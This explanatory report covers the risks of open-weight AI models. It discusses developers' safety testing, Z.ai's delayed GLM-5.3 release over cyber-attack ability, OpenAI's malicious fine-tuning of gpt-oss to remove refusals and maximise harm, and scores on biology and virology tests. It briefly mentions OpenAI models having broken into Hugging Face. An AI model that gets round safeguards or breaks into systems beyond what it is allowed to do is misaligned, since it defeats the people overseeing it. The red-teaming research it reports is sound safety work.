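Absolute risk is the total danger a model poses, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the danger its release adds to that from existing models and tools. Most thresholds are closer to measuring absolute risk because they compare a model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of one. These baselines stay the same even when newer models are widely downloaded.

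Marginal risk also depends on who is using the model. CSIS compares a person's existing skills, money and equipment to a ladder, to which AI adds rungs. A novice may still be far from succeeding after a model has explained every step, while a trained team with a laboratory may have lacked only the little help that the model provides.

Under the marginal view, many open releases look fairly safe. If people can already download GLM-5.2, another open-weight model with the same abilities adds little danger, even if both are above a threshold. But a comparison with a closed model has to account for that model's safeguards, because an attacker who can't get past them gains a lot from an equally capable open model.

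Another problem is that every open-weight release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next one. Each of ten releases could add little marginal risk because it is only slightly more capable than the one before, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

Closed developers also take account of what their competitors do. Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptably low regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic still commits to its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

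OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Keeping them stronger is very easy if the other model is open-weight and users can remove its safeguards.

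## Which developers assess their open-weight models, and what have they reported?

Few developers report testing that would show how close an open-weight model is to a threshold. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria, and most met none. The reviewers argue that developers use evaluation methods inherited from closed models, and that these methods miss risks that come with public weights.

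Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo all came out after the period the review covers, so the RAND result describes the industry's general practices better than it describes the strongest models people can download now.

### Testing a model that other people will change

The developer of a hosted model can test the version that customers will use, but once a model's weights are public, anyone can make new versions. They can do this through fine-tuning, quantisation, distillation, pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging (combining the weights of several models) or steering (shifting the model's internal signals while it runs). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers assess this whole range of versions before a release.

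Tests of the unmodified model give only a lower bound on the worst case, so the framework treats adversarial fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model toward harm, as necessary before an open release. It also calls for auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states, because attackers will have the same access.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) criticises assessments of earlier open-weight models, including Gemma and Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, because a model may refuse to do something it is capable of. Meta had also run uplift trials with Llama 3, and reported that the model gave volunteers no significant advantage over using the internet alone. OpenAI instead tested gpt-oss before publishing its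 weights by training it to be as harmful as possible.

### What the reports on ten popular models covered

Casper and colleagues looked for signs of such testing in developers' own documents. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. They picked each one's most downloaded model as of October and checked the technical reports for any mention of five safety practices. The table shows two of these practices. Its column on safety policies, the documents that set dangerous-capability thresholds, comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That report lists the twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025.

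| Model | Developer | Published safety policy | Selecting training data for safety | Testing a modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Yes | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Gemma 3 | Google | Yes | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | Yes | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | No | A full section | No mention |
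| Qwen3 | Alibaba | No | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reports mentioned the other three practices: training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, and making copies traceable.

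Four of the ten developers had published a safety policy, but only OpenAI reported testing a modified version of its model. So a policy with thresholds doesn't seem to be enough to make a developer run this test, or at least report it. Model size may explain some of this, because several of these models are small, and a developer might reasonably skip an expensive worst-case test on a small model far below the frontier.

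Casper and colleagues measured how much the reports contained, not how good the work was, and they warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. But a reassuring result from a worst-case test would be useful publicity for an open release, and most developers have published none in years, so probably few of them have run such a test. Some may have run one and not published it because they disliked the result, which would be worse.

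The survey also leaves out separate filter models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all published but which users can leave off.

This survey and the RAND review agree, but they aren't independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both.

### American developers with safety policies

Meta published the weights of its early Llama models but has since moved toward closed ones. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), a study by the software analyst firm RedMonk, describes the change. According to a summary of the study by the Japanese outlet @IT, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but never released those of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Meta's newer flagship, Muse Spark, is closed.

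Meta's assessments of its closed models are fairly detailed. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological and cyber risks, and describes tests of both the model's capabilities and its responses to dangerous requests. Meta justified releasing the model in its Meta AI service partly on the grounds that it very reliably refused hazardous chemistry and biology requests. That is a reasonable argument for a hosted model but would be a weak one for publishing the same weights.

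The difference matters in practice because Meta still releases open-weight models. Amazon (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark Open among the open-weight competitors in its benchmark tables. It scored 56.6% on the software engineering test DeepSWE, well below GLM-5.3's 69.5%. A weaker model may need less protection, but Meta would still have to show this by testing what the model could do after others modify it.

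Google took precautions with its closed model, Gemini 3 Pro. But Casper and colleagues found that its report on the open-weight Gemma 3 had only a few sentences on training data and nothing about tests of modified versions of the model.

Amazon, the newest open-weight developer, released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes it as the company's first open-weight model developed in-house. Its 1.1 trillion parameters would take up about 550 GB at 4 bits each, slightly too much for the memory of the largest Mac Studio. The licence lets people run, retrain and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy.

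Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company will identify and manage severe risks. Under it, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) evaluated an earlier Amazon model, Nova 2.0 Lite, for three hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. Those results can't be carried over to Ergo, because it is a different model and was released in a different way.

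Amazon's launch benchmarks for Ergo measure coding, science and office work, and the coding results give some reason to want a cyber assessment. Ergo beat GLM-5.3 by 74.2% to 69.5% on DeepSWE and by 46.2% to 36.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test. Being better at programming doesn't automatically make a model better at hacking, and GLM-5.3 was deliberately trained to find security flaws. But the two skills overlap enough that it isn't safe to assume Ergo is worse at hacking.

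### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral

None of these four companies is on METR's list, so as of December 2025 they had no published thresholds for judging a model. They could still have tested for hazards, and DeepSeek did report some safety testing.

*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 with a safety report. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rated the model higher when combined with DeepSeek's risk-control system. People who download R1 get only the built-in safety. DeepSeek also acknowledged that further training could undo a public model's protections, a risk that testing a modified version would measure.

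OpenAI's gpt-oss study could have set a new industry standard, but Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba later released their own models without presenting comparable evaluations.

Outside organizations have done some of these assessments instead. The cloud company Ubicloud (2026) commissioned a safety study of DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which is older than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the American and British government institutes ran a joint cyber evaluation of K3 in July 2026.

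Casper and colleagues point out that some major open-weight developers don't promise legal protection to outside researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the way. Testing that starts only after the weights are public comes too late to change the release. A government could test models earlier, and the United States has a voluntary review programme for new AI models. In August 2026, MacCarthy reported in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models.

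### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai is the clearest example of a developer changing an open release because of a dangerous ability. On 14 August 2026, it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai hadn't intended such a large jump in the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack.

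Z.ai's own scores show this pattern. The last column converts each gain into points on CAISI's scale, where a 400-point gain means ten times the odds of success. The figures are approximate because the conversion treats each score as a success rate.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 230 |
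| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Building attacks, 869 tasks | 29 solved | 105 solved | 240 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 39 solved | 130 solved | 230 |

On this scale, the gain in building attacks was almost three times the gain in finding flaws, and both attack tests gave about the same figure. GLM-5.3 still scored well below the best closed model in Z.ai's table, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench.

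Z.ai ran all three tests without web tools and blocked all websites except a few that the model needed to install software. An offline copy with the right software already installed should therefore keep most of the ability these tests measured, as long as heavy compression hasn't damaged it.

During the two weeks, people could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's paid service, and selected security partners had access in controlled environments. This was a staged release, one of the practices that Casper and colleagues had found in none of the 2025 reports. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the delay was for safety evaluations and "security hardening".

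Z.ai also stressed the benefits for defenders. Axios reports that the company launched a site listing more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found in software including the Linux kernel, with over 1,000 rated high or critical. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably make the threat grow much faster. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but its own models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

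Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The model card lists the cyber scores but no findings from the safety review. It doesn't describe what the partners tested, what the hardening changed or what result would have stopped the release. Its benchmark table includes no test of biological-weapons risk. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved, though he finds it notable that a company known for fast releases delayed one at all.

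The delay may have had some value even if the model barely changed, since it gave defenders two weeks to use the model before attackers could run it themselves. That isn't long to repair widely used software, however. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

Z.ai kept one form of control through the licence. Companies that sell access to hosted models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This affects a handful of large cloud companies, which are the users most likely to have their own monitoring. Someone running the model on a private machine needs no review, and Z.ai acknowledged when announcing the model that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the weights.

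GLM-5.3 is also evidence that testing only the released version of a model isn't enough. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had been public since June, and all its gains came from further training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and testing it alone wouldn't have shown that the same base could reach 54.4%. Few attackers have Z.ai's computers, staff or training environments, so this doesn't mean that any user could have done the same. But a rival company or a government might have been able to, without Z.ai's permission.

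## What did OpenAI find when it trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible?

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger model to be as harmful as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning and report results for biology and hacking in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The resulting model did worse on most tests than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold. In biology it was at most slightly ahead of the best open-weight models of the time, and the extra training barely improved its hacking.

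### Why refusals make a model look less able

One of OpenAI's biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and estimates that human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained the model further to remove the refusals, which left its general abilities about the same. The new version scored 62.5%, so the original score did not measure the model's ability to answer.

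OpenAI also tried teaching the model new skills, because removing its refusals doesn't show what an attacker could gain from such training. Wallace and colleagues add that someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary science or security work might unintentionally make it more dangerous.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker who had good training software, could collect specialist data, and could spend at least a million dollars on computing. It also assumed the attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the computing for gpt-oss-120b's original training would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices. An attacker with a budget well above OpenAI's minimum could afford that, so the assumption that they couldn't build such a model depends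 mostly on their lacking the expertise.

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. They used OpenAI's own training system for reasoning models and set gpt-oss to its highest reasoning effort. They didn't train the smaller gpt-oss-20b this way because it was less capable. They also left out AI self-improvement, OpenAI's third risk category, because they thought gpt-oss was too far below the High threshold for fine-tuning to bring it up to that level.

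For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, using a mix of public and in-house questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

To train the model for cyberattack, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system or decodes something to find a hidden piece of text. The model practised on 264 of these, at school, university and unclassified levels, using a command line, security software and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

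OpenAI's researchers compared the biology results with those of o3, also without its refusals, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In the main comparison, they used special prompts to get past the other open models' refusals but didn't give those models the malicious fine-tuning or a browser. The comparison therefore probably underestimates the other open models and makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

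### The biology scores

The other three tests cover practical laboratory problems. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn from experience or colleagues. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions about errors in published protocols. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study from 52 protocols that scientists with PhDs had used in their own work and that weren't available online.

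| Model | Tacit knowledge | Written threat questions | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, near-final version | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Without refusals | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Without refusals, with browser | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| The same, with extra biology training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
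| Kimi K2 | 74.6% | 66.6% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8% | 76.8% | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| o3, without refusals, with browser | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Human experts | 80% | About 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

The expert scores are calculated in different ways. The 80% for tacit knowledge comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI puts a strong individual expert at 63%, which every model in the table beat. The median expert scored 42% on ProtocolQA, still well above the fully trained gpt-oss.

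The trained model was therefore far better than experts at writing about biological threats but much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. On ProtocolQA, that work raised the score by 1.7 points, or about two questions. This is too small to count as a real gain, because some of the study's margins of error are several points wide. Asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer didn't help with tacit knowledge or troubleshooting either.

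The trained model and o3 scored about the same on tacit knowledge, though Wallace and colleagues report the difference inconsistently. They write that the trained model beat o3 by one point, but their chart shows it 1.2 points behind, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, o3 was clearly ahead, by 11.0 and 6.5 points.

### How much came from the browser?

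Someone running gpt-oss offline can use a retrained copy but can't search the web. The scores in the table let us separate the two effects:

| Change | Tacit knowledge | Written threat questions | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | −1.0 | +62.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Adding a browser | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Extra biology training | +0.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 |

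The browser helped most on tacit knowledge, where it accounted for almost all of the improvement, probably because some of those questions require tracking down the people who wrote the relevant papers. On the other three tests, the browser and the biology training helped about equally, and most of those gains are small enough to be noise.

The study gives no score for the version most relevant to offline use, a copy with the extra biology training but no browser. If the training added as many points offline as it did with a browser, that copy would score about 67% on tacit knowledge, 67% on the written questions and 25% on each of the other two tests. These estimates are rough because OpenAI trained the model to work with a browser, and they don't account for any papers or manuals the user might have saved beforehand.

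By those estimates, Kimi K2 would outscore the offline copy on tacit knowledge, and Qwen 3 Thinking would outscore it on the written questions. The offline copy would be clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. Losing the browser therefore removes some of the danger OpenAI measured, but it has little effect on the largest change, which came from removing refusals.

### The cyber scores

The cyber training improved the model even less. On the professional capture-the-flag puzzles, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trained model scored 3 percentage points lower than o3. Each score is the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 12 attempts, which is a much easier standard than solving it in one.

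OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a series of connected steps. Every model scored 0% without help. The study suggests that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports none even with hints. Four of the five networks were in the easier category, and OpenAI expected a human professional could solve all five.

The cyber model improved less than the biology model for two reasons. It already refused none of the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score. It also made little use of the browser. It didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Going offline would therefore have made little difference on these puzzles. The browser might matter more in a real attack on a known flaw, because an attacker could read published analyses of the flaw. In these tests, OpenAI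 had blocked pages with solutions.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools or gave up too early on approaches that might have worked, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI tried training it on examples of successful attacks by another model and having it choose the best of several next steps. Neither method added more than four points.

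An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

success rate after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for how often a model repeats its mistakes. If α were 1, every attempt would be independent. If it were 0.5, 100 attempts would help only as much as 10 independent ones. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set.

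That many attempts on a live network would probably alert the defenders. But someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine could make hundreds of attempts without anyone noticing. An offline copy of the model suits this work because each extra attempt takes only time and electricity.

### How far below High was the trained model?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cyber, even after malicious fine-tuning. The cyber conclusion looks sound for August 2025, since the model couldn't complete even the easier simulated attacks. The biology conclusion is less certain.

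None of the four tests directly measures help to a novice, which is the concern behind the High threshold in biology, so OpenAI relied heavily on the comparison with o3. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, notes that o3 was already above the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, so a lot depended on that one test. OpenAI had also begun treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. A model could therefore be below o3 and still be fairly close to the threshold.

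Outside tests also showed a smaller gap between gpt-oss and o3. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biotechnology risks, worked with OpenAI on four more sets of biology questions, including one on virology. The trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included longer tasks and manual testing, o3 was still more reliable and thorough.

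Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but estimated about a 25% chance that people would later consider gpt-oss-120b to have reached the High threshold. Greenblatt still thought the release made the world safer on balance. His doubt seems reasonable. The model's weak troubleshooting is evidence that it was below the threshold, but the tests don't show whether a novice would have needed the model's help with troubleshooting or could have found help elsewhere.

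### What METR checked

METR reviewed the method before the release and published an account of its review in October 2025. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had put through the same process. METR and the other reviewers questioned the researchers in a one-hour session. The results METR saw at that stage were for o4-mini, so it advised on how to test gpt-oss before seeing that model's results.

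OpenAI asked METR for suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of METR's account. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

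METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI made several substantial changes in response:

- It corrected ProtocolQA, after finding that an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and retested every model.
- It added the training data with deliberate errors in laboratory protocols.
- It reported how scores changed with more attempts, and how many failures were due to refusals.
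- It spelled out the attacker's assumed skills and budget.

METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, though the figures in METR's table add up to eight. OpenAI received 22 recommendations in total, including those from SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and acted on 11.

METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer to its remaining urgent request, which was for clear criteria for High. OpenAI first replied that it makes an overall judgement based on test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 and below experts on troubleshooting, but not how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds.

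METR also notes that OpenAI hadn't asked it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, and someone with much less money or skill could then build on the company's work.

### Can each release justify the next?

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little marginal risk because similar open-weight models were already available. They originally ended their abstract by writing that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the conference version (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), they instead wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm is limited.

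The argument is persuasive when applied to gpt-oss alone. An attacker who couldn't get gpt-oss could download DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 and fine-tune that instead. OpenAI's method also probably overstated the difference between gpt-oss and the other models, because OpenAI gave only gpt-oss extra training and a browser.

But the result depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. At first its main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek R1, which the trained gpt-oss beat by 7.0 points on tacit knowledge. Another company's model, Kimi K2, came out during testing and cut the lead to 1.1 points, though gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

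Mowshowitz thinks one of the biology gains looked substantial, and worries that the process can repeat. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, the best of the other open models scored 18.4% and the trained gpt-oss scored 25.7%, a gain of 7.3 points. Two more gains of that size would bring the score to 40.3%, above the 36.4% that OpenAI uses as its expert benchmark.

Mowshowitz also gives the best reply to this worry. If the other developers will release stronger models whatever OpenAI does, OpenAI's restraint won't stop the scores from rising. That is a fair defence of one company's decision, but it doesn't reduce the total risk, and it is weaker if other developers use OpenAI's release to justify their own.

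Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of small advances doesn't carry open models to High or Critical. OpenAI applied an absolute limit to gpt-oss by checking whether it reached High. Such a limit can stop that series only if the other developers have one too. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's limit because its criteria are private.

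The comparison also leaves out hardware requirements. Mowshowitz notes that gpt-oss is much smaller than its competitors. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek R1 would need about 336 GB and Kimi K2 about 500 GB, compared with 65 GB for gpt-oss-120b. A government or a company could run any of them, but gpt-oss has similar biology scores and runs on a high-end laptop. Comparing scores alone therefore understates how big an advance it was for people who want to work offline at home.

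OpenAI also did not measure how much an open-weight model helps someone whom a closed model has refused. The outside reviewers had suggested testing this by using an open model's answers to fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions. That is a reasonable objection to using those questions, but real attackers would ask harmful ones.

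### Better training, better tools and newer models

Eric Wallace described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is fair for most attackers in 2025, since few had anything like OpenAI's training system, but it isn't a limit on what anyone could ever do with the weights.

The study had several gaps that a later attacker could try to fill. The cyber training included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model worked alone with fairly simple tools. Other researchers had already improved results by having several AI agents divide up the work. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that most cyber assessments neglect this kind of repeated improvement. Hacking is well suited to it because attackers can easily check whether an attack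 has worked and have a financial reason to keep going.

More biology knowledge might help too. When OpenAI first trained gpt-oss, it cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data hadn't been cut in this way. Wallace and colleagues say this suggests attackers might not gain much by restoring the missing text. But they didn't test this, and they list that omission among the ways their study may have underestimated the worst case.

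Later progress has also made the cyber result look dated. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached 76% by December, according to GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance*, and OpenAI was warning that its coming models would probably rate High for cybersecurity risk. Both models are closed, and their scores don't show that anyone could train gpt-oss to the same level. But they show that the weaknesses OpenAI found in August, such as poor use of time and tools, weren't lasting limits on AI models in general.

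OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a worst-case study of a newer open-weight model. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss designed to sort content according to a written policy, with a report comparing its basic safety with that of the original models. This comparison is much less informative than malicious fine-tuning of a new and stronger model would be, because gpt-oss-safeguard is built on the same models for a narrow purpose. The August 2025 result therefore covers gpt-oss-120b but not GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or Ergo, whose developers would have to repeat the exercise on their own weights.

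## How do open-weight models score on expert virology and biology tests?

On written biology tests, the best open-weight models seem to be a few months behind closed ones, and some already score above typical human experts. In the clearest comparison, from August 2025, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had maliciously fine-tuned did about as well as o3 on four outside tests. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss.

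Developers rely heavily on such tests to judge how close a model is to a biological threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of the biological-risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, about 50% in OpenAI's, and about 80% in Google DeepMind's. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was one of the three most common tests.

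### How the virology test works

SecureBio designed the VCT to measure practical knowledge that scientists usually pick up from colleagues rather than textbooks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts with an average of just under six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

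Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

The test focuses on methods useful for both medicine and misuse. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The test covers only standard methods that researchers use every day, so a high score shows that a model is good at troubleshooting virology experiments, but not that it has the knowledge to make a weapon.

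SecureBio gave virologists questions in their stated specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. In April 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. It also outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on the questions that person had been given.

### Why experts score only 22%

The experts' score looks very low partly because of how the test is marked. In the multiple-response format, each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others. Someone who misjudges even one statement gets zero for that question.

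Suppose a question has five statements, and a person has the same chance, q, of judging each one correctly. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is:

p = q⁵

An expert who judges 74% of the statements correctly would score 22% on the test, and o3 could score twice that, 44%, by judging 85% correctly. The real questions vary in length and the judgements aren't fully independent, but the marking makes a moderate difference in knowledge look much larger.

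Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that the answer key reflects agreement among several virologists, and any one of them may disagree with it. A model trained on the whole field's writing may predict the group's answer better than one person can. Similarly, in OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, the experts' most common answers scored well above a strong individual's. A laboratory with several experts to consult might therefore gain less from o3 than the 94% figure suggests.

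DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss accept only text, so they can't process the photographs that most of the questions include. SecureBio also reports scores on the 101 text-only questions, which allow a fairer comparison. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which compares 27 models on eight tests, uses the same text-only questions. The best score on them rose more than fourfold in about three years, and o3 again scored about twice as high as the experts. But these questions don't test whether a model could help someone interpret a photograph of their cells.

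### How fast closed models have improved

The table gives scores for closed models on the full VCT. The last two come from tests that SecureBio ran for OpenAI before release, with OpenAI's biology filters turned off.

| Model | Date | Score | Share of virologists beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
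| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release | June 2026 | About 54% | All |

The best VCT score in the table rose about 10 points in the six months to April 2025 and another 10 over the next 14 months. At the later pace, four months of progress equals about 3 points.

That difference is too small for the test to measure reliably. If we treat the 322 questions as a random sample of possible virology questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 322), or about 2.8 points. For the 101 text-only questions, the standard error is about 5 points. Testing both models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but an open-weight model four months behind the closed one could still easily appear level with it or twice as far behind.

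SecureBio gives a much smaller margin, ±0.3 points, for GPT-5.5. It ran the test at least ten times, so this margin probably describes how much the score varied from run to run. Repeating the same 322 questions doesn't show how the model would do on different ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

SecureBio's public dashboard tracks models from nine companies over more than three years. It combines the models' results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. Trends on such an index are a better guide to how far open-weight models lag than any single test, because the combined score depends less on the choice of questions.

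The most useful direct comparison comes from OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, in which Wallace and colleagues used the VCT and three other SecureBio tests that cover molecular biology, dangerous human pathogens and very rare expert knowledge. They didn't run these tests on Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because both models came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

If we count gpt-oss with extra training as having matched o3, the lag in biology was just under four months. An ordinary offline copy, without that training or the browser, would probably score somewhat lower. The result still matters for offline use because gpt-oss-120b fits on a high-end laptop.

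Evidence from 2026 is less precise. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. According to The Next Web, SaferAI concluded that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The article gives no biology scores, so we can't tell whether the gap was the same in both areas.

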